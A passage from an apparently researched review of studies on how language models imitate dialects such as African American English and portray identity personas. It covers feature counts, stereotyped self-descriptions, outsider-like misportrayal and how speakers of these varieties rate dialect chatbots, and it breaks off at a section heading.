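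"Ain't" is much easier to detect, so the results on its grammatical contexts are more reliable. In the interviews, people used "ain't" about as often with "it" as with "he" or "she". Gemma used "ain't" with "it" at eight times the human rate, and Llama at more than five times. The paper reports no "ain't" with "he" or "she" for any of the three models. The models may have learned "ain't" mainly through stock phrases such as "it ain't easy", though the paper doesn't give the full sentences needed to confirm this.

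### Respelling

Grammar counts can miss respelling, a cruder sign of imitation. In *Vernacular?*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, for their beliefs about subjects such as policing and marijuana, and told them to answer only in African American English. The replies were full of respelled words, such as "dey" for "they", "dem" for "them", "fo sho" for "sure" and "nothin'" for "nothing".

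The score they used estimates how closely a text's vocabulary matches tweets associated with African Americans. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.26 when the prompt asked for AAE, but these spellings can raise a score based on words, so the increase may not mean the models succeeded. Aich and colleagues also gave the models transcripts of Black speakers on YouTube discussing the same topics. The transcripts contained no stereotypes, but the models still used stereotyped language.

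Respelling is a traditional tool of mockery, and the Mock Ebonics pages of the 1990s relied on it. It can make a speaker look ignorant even when the pronunciation is ordinary, as with "nothin'", which many people who write standard English say. But AAE speakers also respell words themselves. One tweet in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* has "Imma" for "I'm going to".

Interview transcripts are a poor reference for dialect spelling because the transcriber chose the spelling. A speaker may have said "dey" in every sentence while the transcriber typed "they". Tweets are better, since the writers spelled the words themselves. A researcher could count how often tweeters and the persona each write "dey" out of all the times they write either "dey" or "they". If tweeters wrote "dey" once in 50 times and the persona wrote it half the time, the persona would exaggerate the dialect.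 This would be more worrying in a formal text such as a letter to a bank.

### Newer tests and other varieties

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tried to get models to use AAE without mentioning dialect in the instructions. They took 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from CORAAL and had models write the next turn. The instructions included a one-line summary of what the real speaker said next, so that the comparison would be about form more than content.

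The models were small versions from 2025. GPT-4.1 mini used at least one of five AAE features in 7.5% of its turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 7.1%, or 5.0% when it reasoned before answering. The real speakers did so in 14% of theirs, but that is only 14 of 100 turns, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The dialect also appeared unevenly across conversations. Each model wrote 50 versions of every turn. In most conversations, few or none of the versions contained a feature, but in a handful, 46 or more did. A researcher who looked only at the average could miss that a model uses Standard English with most people and thick dialect with a few.

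The same study shows how much the choice of detector matters. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to find AAE features in the transcripts, Gemini with reasoning did best, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.98, although it used AAE least in its own turns. Without reasoning, its precision was only 0.57. A smaller classifier trained on CORAAL had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.70. They used this classifier to count features in the generated turns because it was independent of the models they were testing. The rates above therefore come from a detector that misses nearly a third of real cases.

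Evidence on other varieties also mostly points to underuse. When Kou and colleagues asked three open models to reply in Singlish, the models used its features at 25 to 39% of the rate in real text messages from Singapore. For AAE, the figure was 41 to 59% of the rate in real tweets. But this score can't reveal caricature, because it caps each feature at the human rate before averaging. A model that used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers would still get full marks for it.

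Training can make a model that underuses a dialect overuse it. In one experiment, Kou and colleagues rewarded a small model for replying in dialect whenever the user wrote in it. Its Singlish replies ended up with about 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the user's message, and some dialect also appeared in replies to people who wrote in Standard English. A developer who responds to complaints about missing dialect could produce a caricature by accident.

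British English is less stigmatized, but models don't fully adopt it either. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared short answers with American and British reference texts, using overlapping sequences of two to five words. Asking for British English moved the answers closer to the British texts but didn't reliably remove the American default.

Models seem to handle vocabulary and spelling better than grammar. *DialectLLM* studied nine national varieties and found that leading models could swap words and spellings well once they had explicit rules. The models reverted to standard grammar even when instructed not to, and the researchers had to apply the grammar rules one at a time. A persona that combines local words with standard grammar may therefore reflect an ordinary weakness of the technology, though it will still sound like an outsider who has learned a few expressions.

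### Does post-training suppress dialect grammar?

Dunlap and McCoy suggest that post-training may explain some of the missing grammar. Developers train models to avoid language that seems offensive or improper, and this may also steer them away from legitimate AAE.

GPT-4o-mini's interviews fit this explanation. Gemma's and Llama's fit it poorly, because both models overused "ain't", which has one of the worst reputations of any word in school. Dunlap and McCoy couldn't test the idea directly because all three models had already been through post-training.

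Kou and colleagues compared the same models before and after post-training. They used tweets written by people in African American English, each paired with a Standard English translation, and measured how much of the difference between the two versions carried over into the models' replies. With the tweets in a chat format, three OLMo 2 models carried over 6 to 15% of the difference before post-training and about 1% after. This drop looks like suppression, but how much there was to suppress depended on the format. When the researchers laid out the same exchange as a transcript, the models carried over hardly any of the difference even before post-training.

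Post-training also seems to leave much of a model's knowledge of AAE in place. The three models that produced AAE on request used its features at only about 1% of the human rate by default, so post-training seems to have changed when they use AAE more than whether they can. Giving one of these models a community persona without naming a dialect barely changed how much AAE it used.

The cause of the change is less clear. Kou and colleagues found detectable AAE or Singlish grammar in fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data they examined. Trainers can't have marked down many replies for using dialect if so few conversations contained it. A general preference for polished prose could produce the change without any judgment about AAE.

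Reward models, which score replies during some kinds of post-training, may add to the pressure toward standard English. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 of them on pairs of texts with the same meaning. All 17 scored machine-translated African American English (AAE) below the standard original, and all scored standard replies higher even when the prompt was in AAE. On human-written texts, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The low scores for machine-translated AAE may therefore partly reflect awkward translation.

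Suppression could also affect some constructions more than others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured how strongly six open models preferred a standard continuation over one in AAE. The preference was strongest when the text contained syntactic features, especially negative concord, and weaker for habitual "be". This is consistent with the shortage of negative concord in all three of Dunlap and McCoy's models, at least in the interviews, but it doesn't explain the shortage of habitual "be".

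### Whose speech is the reference?

A rate from a corpus describes the speakers recorded in it. CORAAL has eight components from different places and periods, with 222 main speakers according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). Its locations include Washington, Atlanta, Rochester and Detroit. Dunlap and McCoy describe the corpus as confined to the East Coast, although Detroit is in the Midwest. A researcher checking a persona from Los Angeles should still use data from another source.

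Some of the speakers were born in the late nineteenth century, so a persona aged 25 could differ from the corpus average because it talks like a young person. The tweets are from 2013 and their slang is now old, so a model that matched them perfectly would sound dated, which is one of the signs of mockery in the films. The dialect in TwitterAAE was also inferred from information about the users, so some tweets may come from people imitating the dialect.

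Speech and writing differ as well. People in an interview hesitate, interrupt themselves and respond to the interviewer. They may also speak more formally to a stranger, which is why De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews by Black interviewers who were close to the speaker. The models wrote continuous life stories, which are more like a memoir than a conversation. Survey answers and a companion's chat messages differ from both, and neither corpus is an ideal reference for them.

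Dunlap and McCoy checked whether their human rates were stable by drawing ten random samples of 2,000 sentences, and the rates hardly varied. They say the samples came from CORAAL, but "ain't" appears in them at about 2.4 per hundred, which matches the tweets and is nearly three times the interview rate. The check therefore probably doesn't cover the CORAAL interviews.

Pooling all the speakers also hides how much they differ. If half of them use a feature constantly and half never do, no speaker uses it at the average rate. A thousand personas that all used it at that rate would match the corpus average exactly but show none of the variation among real speakers. It would be better to calculate a rate for each speaker and each persona, then compare the two distributions. A persona would then count as exaggerated if it used a feature more than nearly every real speaker of similar age and background.

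### Accurate grammar with a demeaning story

A model could use every dialect feature at the right rate and in the right environment and still produce text that mocks the people it portrays. Hill's greeting card with "Adiós" on the front was in correct Spanish, for example, and a comedian who grew up speaking AAE can ridicule another speaker without making a grammatical mistake. Listeners can also hear exaggeration when the counts show the reverse. The six models that leaned toward Standard English wrote continuations that native speakers often found exaggerated, 35% of the time in one test.

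The life stories in Dunlap and McCoy's study show why content needs a separate check. They read ten from each model and found recurring themes: absent fathers, too little money, neighborhoods full of drug dealers and sirens, and narrators who often escaped through basketball or the military. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring younger people. GPT-4o-mini used the fewest dialect features overall but still produced the escape stories, so counting grammatical features would not have revealed them.

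The tone was often upbeat. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 0.26, compared with 0.135 for people's. Gemma and Llama, at 0.146 and 0.160, were only slightly more positive than people. Dunlap and McCoy describe the result as melodrama with lessons attached. A filter for negative language would let most of it through.

Thirty stories are a small sample, and some of CORAAL's speakers surely had hard childhoods too. Dunlap and McCoy compared the models' grammar with the corpus, but not the plots of the stories. Researchers could do so by counting how many speakers in the interviews mention an absent father or a way out of the neighborhood.

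## Stereotyped content and outsiders' views in persona outputs

Persona outputs can caricature a group even in flawless Standard English if they keep returning to the same few subjects. For example, a Black persona who calls herself resilient in every answer is a caricature, even though the word is a compliment.

### Flattering stereotypes

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for self-descriptions with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions, covering every combination of five races or ethnicities and three genders. Later researchers have reused the method.

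The human texts for comparison came from *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* by Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022). They asked Black and white crowdworkers to describe themselves, then to do so again as if they were of the other race. The descriptions by people imagining themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes.

Cheng and colleagues first counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models used more of these words than the human writers did, but only inoffensive ones such as "tall" and "athletic". Oddly, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the Black stereotype list than its Black personas did, partly because the model described white men as tall and athletic too.

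Searching personas for listed stereotypes misses any that aren't on the list. The researchers therefore looked for words that distinguish a group's personas from those of an unmarked group, one that people treat as the default and usually don't label. They counted white people and men as unmarked, since American writers often mention race only when a person isn't white. They found these words with the log-odds method that CoMPosT later adopted.

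The words "strength" and "resilience" distinguished Black personas, especially those of Black women. The distinguishing words were "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latinas, and "identity" and "norms" for nonbinary personas. The words for white personas were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blonde" and "freckles". No word in the main results had a negative sentiment score.

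Cheng and colleagues object to the flattering words as essentializing, which means treating a few fixed traits as what makes someone a member of the group. Praising Black women for surviving hardship can also make the hardship seem normal. The researchers cite work that links the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health. That work concerns what people expect of Black women, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's compliment does similar damage.

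A compliment can also raise a doubt. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect remarks to be relevant, so if a manager introduces two new accountants and adds that one of them is honest, listeners may doubt the honesty of both. Among GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and readers may infer that independence is unusual in women. A developer who replaces a stereotype with its opposite can therefore still remind readers of the stereotype.

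Flattering self-descriptions don't mean that models rate a group favorably. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues) compared how five open models and 193 people rated 50 groups. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did, and white, heterosexual men more positively.

### How the prompt's wording changes the content

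Lutz and colleagues looked for marked words in the outputs of five newer open models, using 15 groups and two tasks, a self-description and a social media bio. "Resilience" was among the ten most frequent marked words for Black women, Black men and Black nonbinary people, and for no other group. "Heritage" made the top ten for eight of the nine Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups, but for no white group. The list for white men included "outdoor", "computer" and "beer".

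This table shows the estimated change in the number of marked words when a name replaced the plain label and when an interview replaced the instruction "You are".

| Model | Name instead of label | Interview instead of "You are" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

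Both changes also lowered the share of Black personas with words like "resilience" and the share of non-white personas with words like "heritage".

Models sometimes wrote in a language other than English when given a Hispanic persona, although every prompt was in English. Overall, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. The marked words "mujer", "hombre" and "que" suggest that the language was mainly Spanish. When the prompt began "Think of a Hispanic woman" or "Think of a Hispanic man", OLMo 2 32B used another language in 98.8% of self-descriptions and Gemma in 69.5%. With the interview format, both figures fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. It used another language more often in the interview format (12.6%) than after "You are" (8.3%).

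Lutz and colleagues see this as an example of the perpetual foreigner stereotype, in which others treat someone as an outsider however long their family has lived in the country. Few Hispanic Americans would answer an English question in Spanish without a reason, though many write in Spanish. Texts that mix the two languages are harder to judge. One bio lists "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra" (coffee, books and good vibes), which could be Mock Spanish or the way a bilingual person writes.

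A prompt might reduce stereotypes by making the group harder to recognize. For example, the models sometimes took "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" to be a man from Paris, although the surname was chosen to suggest a Black American. But the interview format also brought survey answers closer to those of the real group in four of the five models, so it doesn't seem to reduce stereotypes just by hiding the identity. Using names didn't make survey answers significantly worse in four of the five models.

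The results for Gemma need more caution. In the interview format, Gemma often answered as an AI instead of as the persona, and for some combinations of prompt and group it did so in every reply. The researchers excluded those replies. With less text, fewer words can reach statistical significance, so some of Gemma's apparent improvement may come from the exclusions.

### What real people write about themselves

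Lutz and colleagues assume that race and gender alone shouldn't make self-descriptions easy to tell apart, but they didn't collect any from people. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for *A Tale of Two Identities*, asking 126 Americans six open questions about topics such as their average day, values and skills. They then asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, the same questions, using personas matched to the participants. Some prompts gave only the participant's race, while the fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

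The table gives examples of the words that most distinguished each group from white personas, both in the models' texts and in people's own.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz | analytical, career, friendly |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom | business, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, anime, games |
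| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots | technical, science, god |
| White | hiking, town, honesty | husband, southern, son |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic othering. Othering means classifying people as "not one of us" and reducing them to that difference. Here, the model makes a minority identity extremely visible and the person less believable. The researchers call the flattering tone that often comes with it "benevolent bias". On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while Hispanic participants averaged 0.48.

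The right-hand column also contains stereotyped words. Asian participants did write about math and anime more than the comparison group, so a test that treated every stereotyped word as an error would reject some truthful self-descriptions.

*Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, Penn State's account of the study, describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman might mention one or two of these subjects, but people generally didn't mention them all. They talked about work, parenting, volunteering and their health. A researcher could therefore count how many stereotyped subjects appear together in one persona's answers, rather than flagging each one.

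The models' minority personas also varied less than their white personas. When the prompt gave only a race, the diversity score was 1.68 for white personas but 1.11 for Asian personas and 1.10 for American Indian or Alaska Native ones. Real people scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group. The published formula is an average that can't rise much above 1 in groups of this size, so it is unclear what scale these scores use. The groups can still be ranked if the researchers calculated every score the same way.

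The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The participants were asked about themselves, while a model given only the word "Black" had nothing else to write about. The fuller prompts partly address this objection, because race remained the main theme even when they included the person's job and relationship status.

There is less evidence from other countries. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested personas defined by religion, gender and politics in Bangladesh. Human-written answers scored higher than the models' in every category of a questionnaire about how people perceive personas.

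### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

Mock language depends on outsiders' image of a group. The closest measured counterpart for persona outputs comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They tested whether a persona's answers more closely resemble what group members write or what outsiders write when imitating members. They call a closer match to outsiders "misportrayal".

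The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, generation or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then assigned the same identities as personas to 2023 versions of Llama 2 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

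The researchers first removed words that named the identity, such as "woman", so that those words couldn't create a match on their own. One measure compared each model answer's distance from the most similar answer by a group member with its distance from the most similar answer by an outsider. Another used the average distance to all the answers in each set. The researchers calculated both with sentence embeddings and again with shared words and word pairs. Two further measures compared answers after sorting them onto a five-point scale, such as from conservative to liberal.

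Each question has 24 comparisons, from six measures applied to four models. The table shows how many of these comparisons had persona outputs significantly closer to outsiders' views, for the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" and for two political questions.

| Persona | What is it like? | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
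| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, Generation Z personas (27 of 48) and personas of women (26 of 48) were also closer to outsiders more often than not. The effect didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase a complaint positively.

When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Someone who can see may imagine that blindness affects every opinion a blind person has. People also tend to exaggerate how extreme other groups are. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes survey research in which American partisans overestimated the other party's willingness to undermine democracy. A model that learned about Republicans mainly from Democrats,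 or the reverse, could pick up the same exaggeration.

The counts measure how consistent the tendency is, but not how large. The 24 comparisons also reuse the same texts, so they are not 24 independent tests. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so a persona could be closer to outsiders by a very small margin. The human answers differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but the personas for those groups did not consistently resemble outsiders.

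Some participants may also have used a chatbot. Wang and colleagues estimated that 6 of the 100 outsiders who imitated nonbinary people did so, compared with 2 of the 100 nonbinary participants. For women, they estimated that 8 outsiders and none of the women used one. They kept these answers because they had no reliable way to filter them out. A few machine-written answers among the outsiders would make the models' answers look more like outsiders' answers, particularly on the measures that use only the most similar answer. This makes the results for nonbinary people and women less certain. The researchers didn't check for chatbot use in the answers about white people or people with impaired vision.

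### Why a model might write like an outsider

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, which rarely separates what members of a group say from what is said about them. A blind accountant who posts advice on mortgages probably won't mention that she is blind, so nothing connects her advice with blind people. Text containing the words "a blind person" is more likely to be about blindness, and may well be by a sighted author. A model told to speak as a blind person has learned what to associate with those words mostly from this second kind of text.

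If this is right, names should work better than labels, because writers' names often appear next to what they wrote. The researchers tested eight names, such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man". Names usually moved Black personas' answers closer to those of group members, except for Black men on Llama 2. White names helped less. This fits the explanation poorly, because white people rarely mention their own race, so the label "White person" should be especially misleading and replacing it with a name should help more.

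Another possible explanation is that the task required the outsiders and the model to pretend, but not the members. Anyone told to speak as a person with impaired vision may assume that eyesight should matter to the answer. Researchers could test this by asking blind participants to answer "from the perspective of a person with impaired vision" and checking whether they also start to mention images of the border.

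Safety training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the pattern held across all four models, including Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which was trained on data stripped of moralizing answers. But it may affect the tone, and Cheng and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias had produced some of the flattering words. Models could pick up stereotyped subjects from the training text and then lose the insulting ones in later training.

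### Flattening, then and now

Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups, as each model's 100 answers for a group varied less than those of 100 members on nearly every measure. Once sorted onto the five-point scale, answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. Answers from their nonbinary personas often included complaints that people ignored their pronouns, as if all nonbinary people used "they". One nonbinary participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

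The researchers attribute flattening to training, which rewards models for predicting the most likely text and so favors a group's most common answer. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Newer models still understate the differences between people, though not always by reducing them to group stereotypes. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of 131 moral questions. In every model, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers, so conservative and liberal personas hardly differed.

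Xiao and colleagues say the models keep only a persona's most stereotypical attributes. Their moral results don't fit that description well, since politics is an obvious attribute to keep. Their personality results fit better. In Qwen3-32B, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, while a difference of 2 counts as huge in research on people. The same model can therefore exaggerate an attribute in one task and almost completely ignore a different one in another task.

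### Immigration and a laptop

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as a Hispanic woman, first about immigration policy and then about a new laptop. Her family's heritage may well be relevant to immigration policy, as race was to the Black persona's discussion of statues, but it has little to do with the laptop.

A search for marked words would flag "heritage" in both answers. The comparison used by Wang and colleagues works better because it shows how often real members raise the subject. Suppose 35 of 100 Hispanic women mention their family's origins when asked about immigration, but only 1 does when asked about the laptop. If the model mentions origins in 40 of 100 immigration answers and 30 of 100 laptop answers, its rate looks reasonable for immigration but too high for the laptop. If outsiders imitating Hispanic women mention origins in 28 of 100 laptop answers, the model is also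 much closer to the imitators than to the members.

The immigration answers could still be caricatures even if the persona mentions her parents' journey about as often as real women do. She might always use it to argue for more open borders, while some real women would say that their parents waited years for a visa and that others should too. The researcher would need to compare the positions people take and the reasons they give, as well as the subjects they mention.

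Members of a group can also differ from other people in their opinions without mentioning the group. Wang and colleagues chose to ask the disability personas about immigration because it was one of the two political topics, out of seven, on which opinions were most closely related to disability. That relationship doesn't mean that people base their views on border security on their eyesight. A persona with impaired vision could reflect the statistical difference by answering a little differently on average, without mentioning images it can't see.

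The prompt for the laptop question may not need to specify ethnicity. Companies that test products on personas often want a wide range of reactions, and Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't require demographic labels. Short random biographies, with details such as a cat named George, produced the widest range in three of the four models, partly because the answers repeated those details. A laptop company could describe what each person uses a computer for and how much they can spend, rather than their ethnicity.

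## How members of the group judge the imitation

Counting words can show that a persona overuses "ain't" or keeps mentioning its heritage, but not how people will react to it. In Hill's account, a mock register works only when the hearer supplies a demeaning image of the group. Members of the group have usually seen that image before, so their reactions provide evidence that the text alone can't. However, researchers can easily misread these reactions if they ask only whether an imitation is good.

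### Authenticity, appropriateness and offense

A text is authentic if a speaker of the variety could plausibly have produced it. It is appropriate if it suits the occasion, the speaker and the person addressed, and it is offensive if it insults or belittles someone. If a bank's chatbot announced an overdraft in African American English (AAE), a customer who speaks AAE might find the message authentic and inoffensive but inappropriate. A thank-you card from someone still learning the dialect might be inauthentic because it misuses "be", but not offensive.

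In an experiment reported in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), one participant granted that some Black people speak the way the AI agent did, "but here it feels insulting". Another said that the agent didn't seem to know how to speak "proper English". This second complaint is about African American English itself, so a perfect imitation would have drawn it too.

### Outputs that pass as authentic

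Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about whether and where they wanted language models to produce African American English (AAE), and separately had 228 Black Americans annotate AAE text for authenticity. When the prompt contained suitable instructions and examples of AAE, annotators rated the models' outputs about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

The survey respondents tended to prefer Mainstream U.S. English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. They also wanted to decide for themselves when a model should use AAE.

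The model's outputs matched the transcripts in ratings, which suggests that they weren't crude, but transcripts are an imperfect standard. They lose the speaker's pronunciation and may keep hesitations and half-finished sentences that look odd in print, so a model's tidy paragraph could get the same rating as a transcript without resembling it much. The result also depends on having examples in the prompt. A survey prompt that says only "I am a Black woman" includes none, so the model's output may be much less authentic.

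### Text and voice in chatbots

AAE speakers were less enthusiastic when they judged chatbots in particular jobs. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 ten-turn conversations, divided equally among customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and social companionship. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, rewrite the chatbot's side in the voice of a middle-aged woman without changing the content. Each model was told to use a little AAE in one version, a mixture of AAE and standard English in another, and AAE so heavy that outsiders would struggle to follow it in a third. The researchers compared the resulting nine chatbots with one that used standard English.

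The judges were 12 university students who had grown up around AAE and still used it often. On five-point scales, they gave the standard English chatbot the best average on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for the job. Scores generally fell as the dialect became heavier. But the students mostly seem to have found AAE unsuitable rather than insulting, since they rated the light and medium versions about as inoffensive as standard English, and even the heavy versions stayed on the inoffensive side of the scale.

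The heavy versions averaged more than three respellings or other signs of pronunciation per turn. In one conversation, a student asks for help with math word problems, and Llama's heavy version opens its advice with "Fust t'ing" and spells "figure" as "figger". Finch and colleagues think such changes probably explain the low scores. This is plausible, given how much the Mock Ebonics pages relied on respelling, but the experiment didn't test the effect of respelling separately. A researcher could restore the standard spelling in the heavy versions, keep the grammar unchanged and see whether the scores rise.

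Judges also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt specified a middle-aged woman. In one example, a customer is looking for her husband at a motel, and the motel's chatbot calls her "Baby girl". The prompt had warned against overusing such endearments.

The design may have biased the ratings against AAE in two ways. In the published examples, the chatbot replies in AAE to users who write in standard English. The rating screen also showed the "AAVE Chatbot" beside the "Original Chatbot", so the judges could tell which one was the imitation.

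The results changed when the chatbots spoke aloud. Eight AAE speakers, some of whom had also judged the text, heard a synthetic voice based on a Black woman's interview in CORAAL, the corpus of African American speech. They rated this voice highest when it read standard English, above a Standard American voice reading the same words. When the chatbot used a little AAE, they still rated it above the Standard American one on warmth, similarity to themselves and their wish to use it. They again rated heavy AAE poorly.

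The improvements were modest and came from very few people, but they are evidence against the idea that AAE speakers simply want a machine to sound white. Text can suggest a Black speaker only through grammar, slang or spelling, all of which are often used for mockery, while a voice can do so through rhythm and pronunciation and keep the wording standard.

### AAE and Queer slang

Basoah and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the words and phrases associated with LGBTQ+ people, especially in drag culture. Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as what color watch a woman was wearing. An agent offered help with every question. One agent used standard English and the other used the participant's variety.

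Participants saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "Of course, I think it's...", without the answer itself. They chose between using the agent's response and working out the answer themselves. Reliance was the share of questions on which they used the agent. They rated their trust in each agent by how honest, trustworthy, dependable and reliable it was. They also rated their satisfaction, their frustration and the agent's social presence, meaning how warm, sociable and personal it felt. Finally, they picked the agent they preferred and explained why.

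The numerical results cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who said one agent definitely used their variety and the other didn't use it at all.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the standard English agent | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Reliance on the agent using their variety | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Trust | Higher for standard English | No clear difference |
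| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English | Lower with standard English |
| Social presence | No clear difference | Higher for Queer slang |
| Preferred the standard English agent | 70% | 50% |

The reliance gap was 3.5 percentage points among AAE speakers, or about one question in 30, and 2.5 points among Queer slang speakers. Only the gap among AAE speakers was statistically significant (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.085), although the paper's abstract reports that both groups relied more on standard English. The two gaps are too close to show that the groups differ in reliance, but the groups' preferences differed much more clearly.

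#### What participants objected to

Participants' comments give little support to Basoah and colleagues' explanation that AAE speakers preferred standard English mainly because the agent failed to use AAE naturally or respectfully. In their counts, 17 of the 498 AAE speakers called the agent unnatural, 13 treated it as a joke and 7 found it disrespectful. Far more said they found standard English clearer (78) or liked its formality (58).

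Queer slang speakers complained of disrespect more often (26 of 487), and 34 said the slang was exaggerated. One wrote that "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", and another thought the agent was mocking LGBTQ people. But 156 made positive comments, including one who enjoyed "being called diva". So the group that complained more about disrespect also liked the imitation more. The counts probably understate offense in both groups, because the researchers asked people to explain a preference, and many wouldn't list every objection.

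#### What the agents said

The wording of the agents' lines complicates the comparison. GPT-4 translated standard English phrases into AAE using examples from CORAAL and from tweets. The researchers then showed each phrase to five people from any background and kept it if at least four of them picked AAE from a list of dialects.

Half of the ten phrases that survived the screening begin with "Fa sho". Another, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", introduced the answer to a question about which player had caught the most passes. Habitual "be" doesn't fit there, because the answer is a single fact about one video. The screening kept phrases that a mixed group of people recognized as AAE, so it may have favored emblematic features over accurate grammar. Participants who said the agent sounded like a prank could have been reacting to a mock register that the screening helped create.

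For the Queer slang, GPT-4 imitated the drag performers RuPaul, Trixie and Katya, and the entertainer T.S. Madison. Stage performers exaggerate as part of their act, so complaints about exaggeration are unsurprising.

The Queer slang agent also used slang only in the greeting, as in "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's". The AAE agent's slang changed how certain it sounded, turning "I'm fairly certain" into "kinda certain". People deciding whether to accept an answer have reason to trust "kinda certain" less than "fairly certain" in any dialect. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because people usually learn AAE at home as children and Queer slang later in life. That may be true, but the different wording could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

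### Do the studies conflict?

Sandoval's annotators found the models' AAE as authentic as real speech, but AAE speakers in the other two experiments mostly preferred standard English. Much of this conflict arises because Sandoval's study measured authenticity and the other two measured preference. An annotator can believe that a Black speaker would say a sentence and still not want to hear it from a shopping assistant.

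The three teams also used different baselines. Sandoval and colleagues compared the outputs with transcripts of real speech, while the other two teams compared them with a standard English chatbot. The same reply could tie with a transcript and lose to standard English. None of the teams tested a chatbot whose AAE lines came from a person who speaks it. If AAE speakers preferred standard English to that chatbot as well, the model's writing would not be the main problem.

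The setting probably explains part of the conflict too. Four of the five areas Finch and colleagues tested were services or professional roles, and Basoah's participants were answering factual questions. Based on Sandoval's survey, people would prefer standard English in most of these situations. Social companionship is the exception, but the published averages combine all five areas, so AAE could have done better there without the averages showing it.

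Differences in prompting are a weaker explanation. Finch and colleagues described the dialect to the models without giving examples, which may have made the outputs less authentic. But Basoah and colleagues gave examples and most AAE speakers still chose the other agent, so examples may improve a model's AAE without making people want it.

All three studies relied on Black Americans or AAE speakers for their main results, so the use of outsiders doesn't explain why the findings conflict. A large improvement in the models is also an unlikely explanation, because all three papers appeared in 2025. Newer models may well write more convincing AAE, but people who want a formal answer from a help desk would still object to it.

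Avoiding AAE altogether doesn't satisfy everyone either. African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize AAE and when they imitated it, according to research by Basoah that De Timmerman and colleagues cite.

### Who should judge

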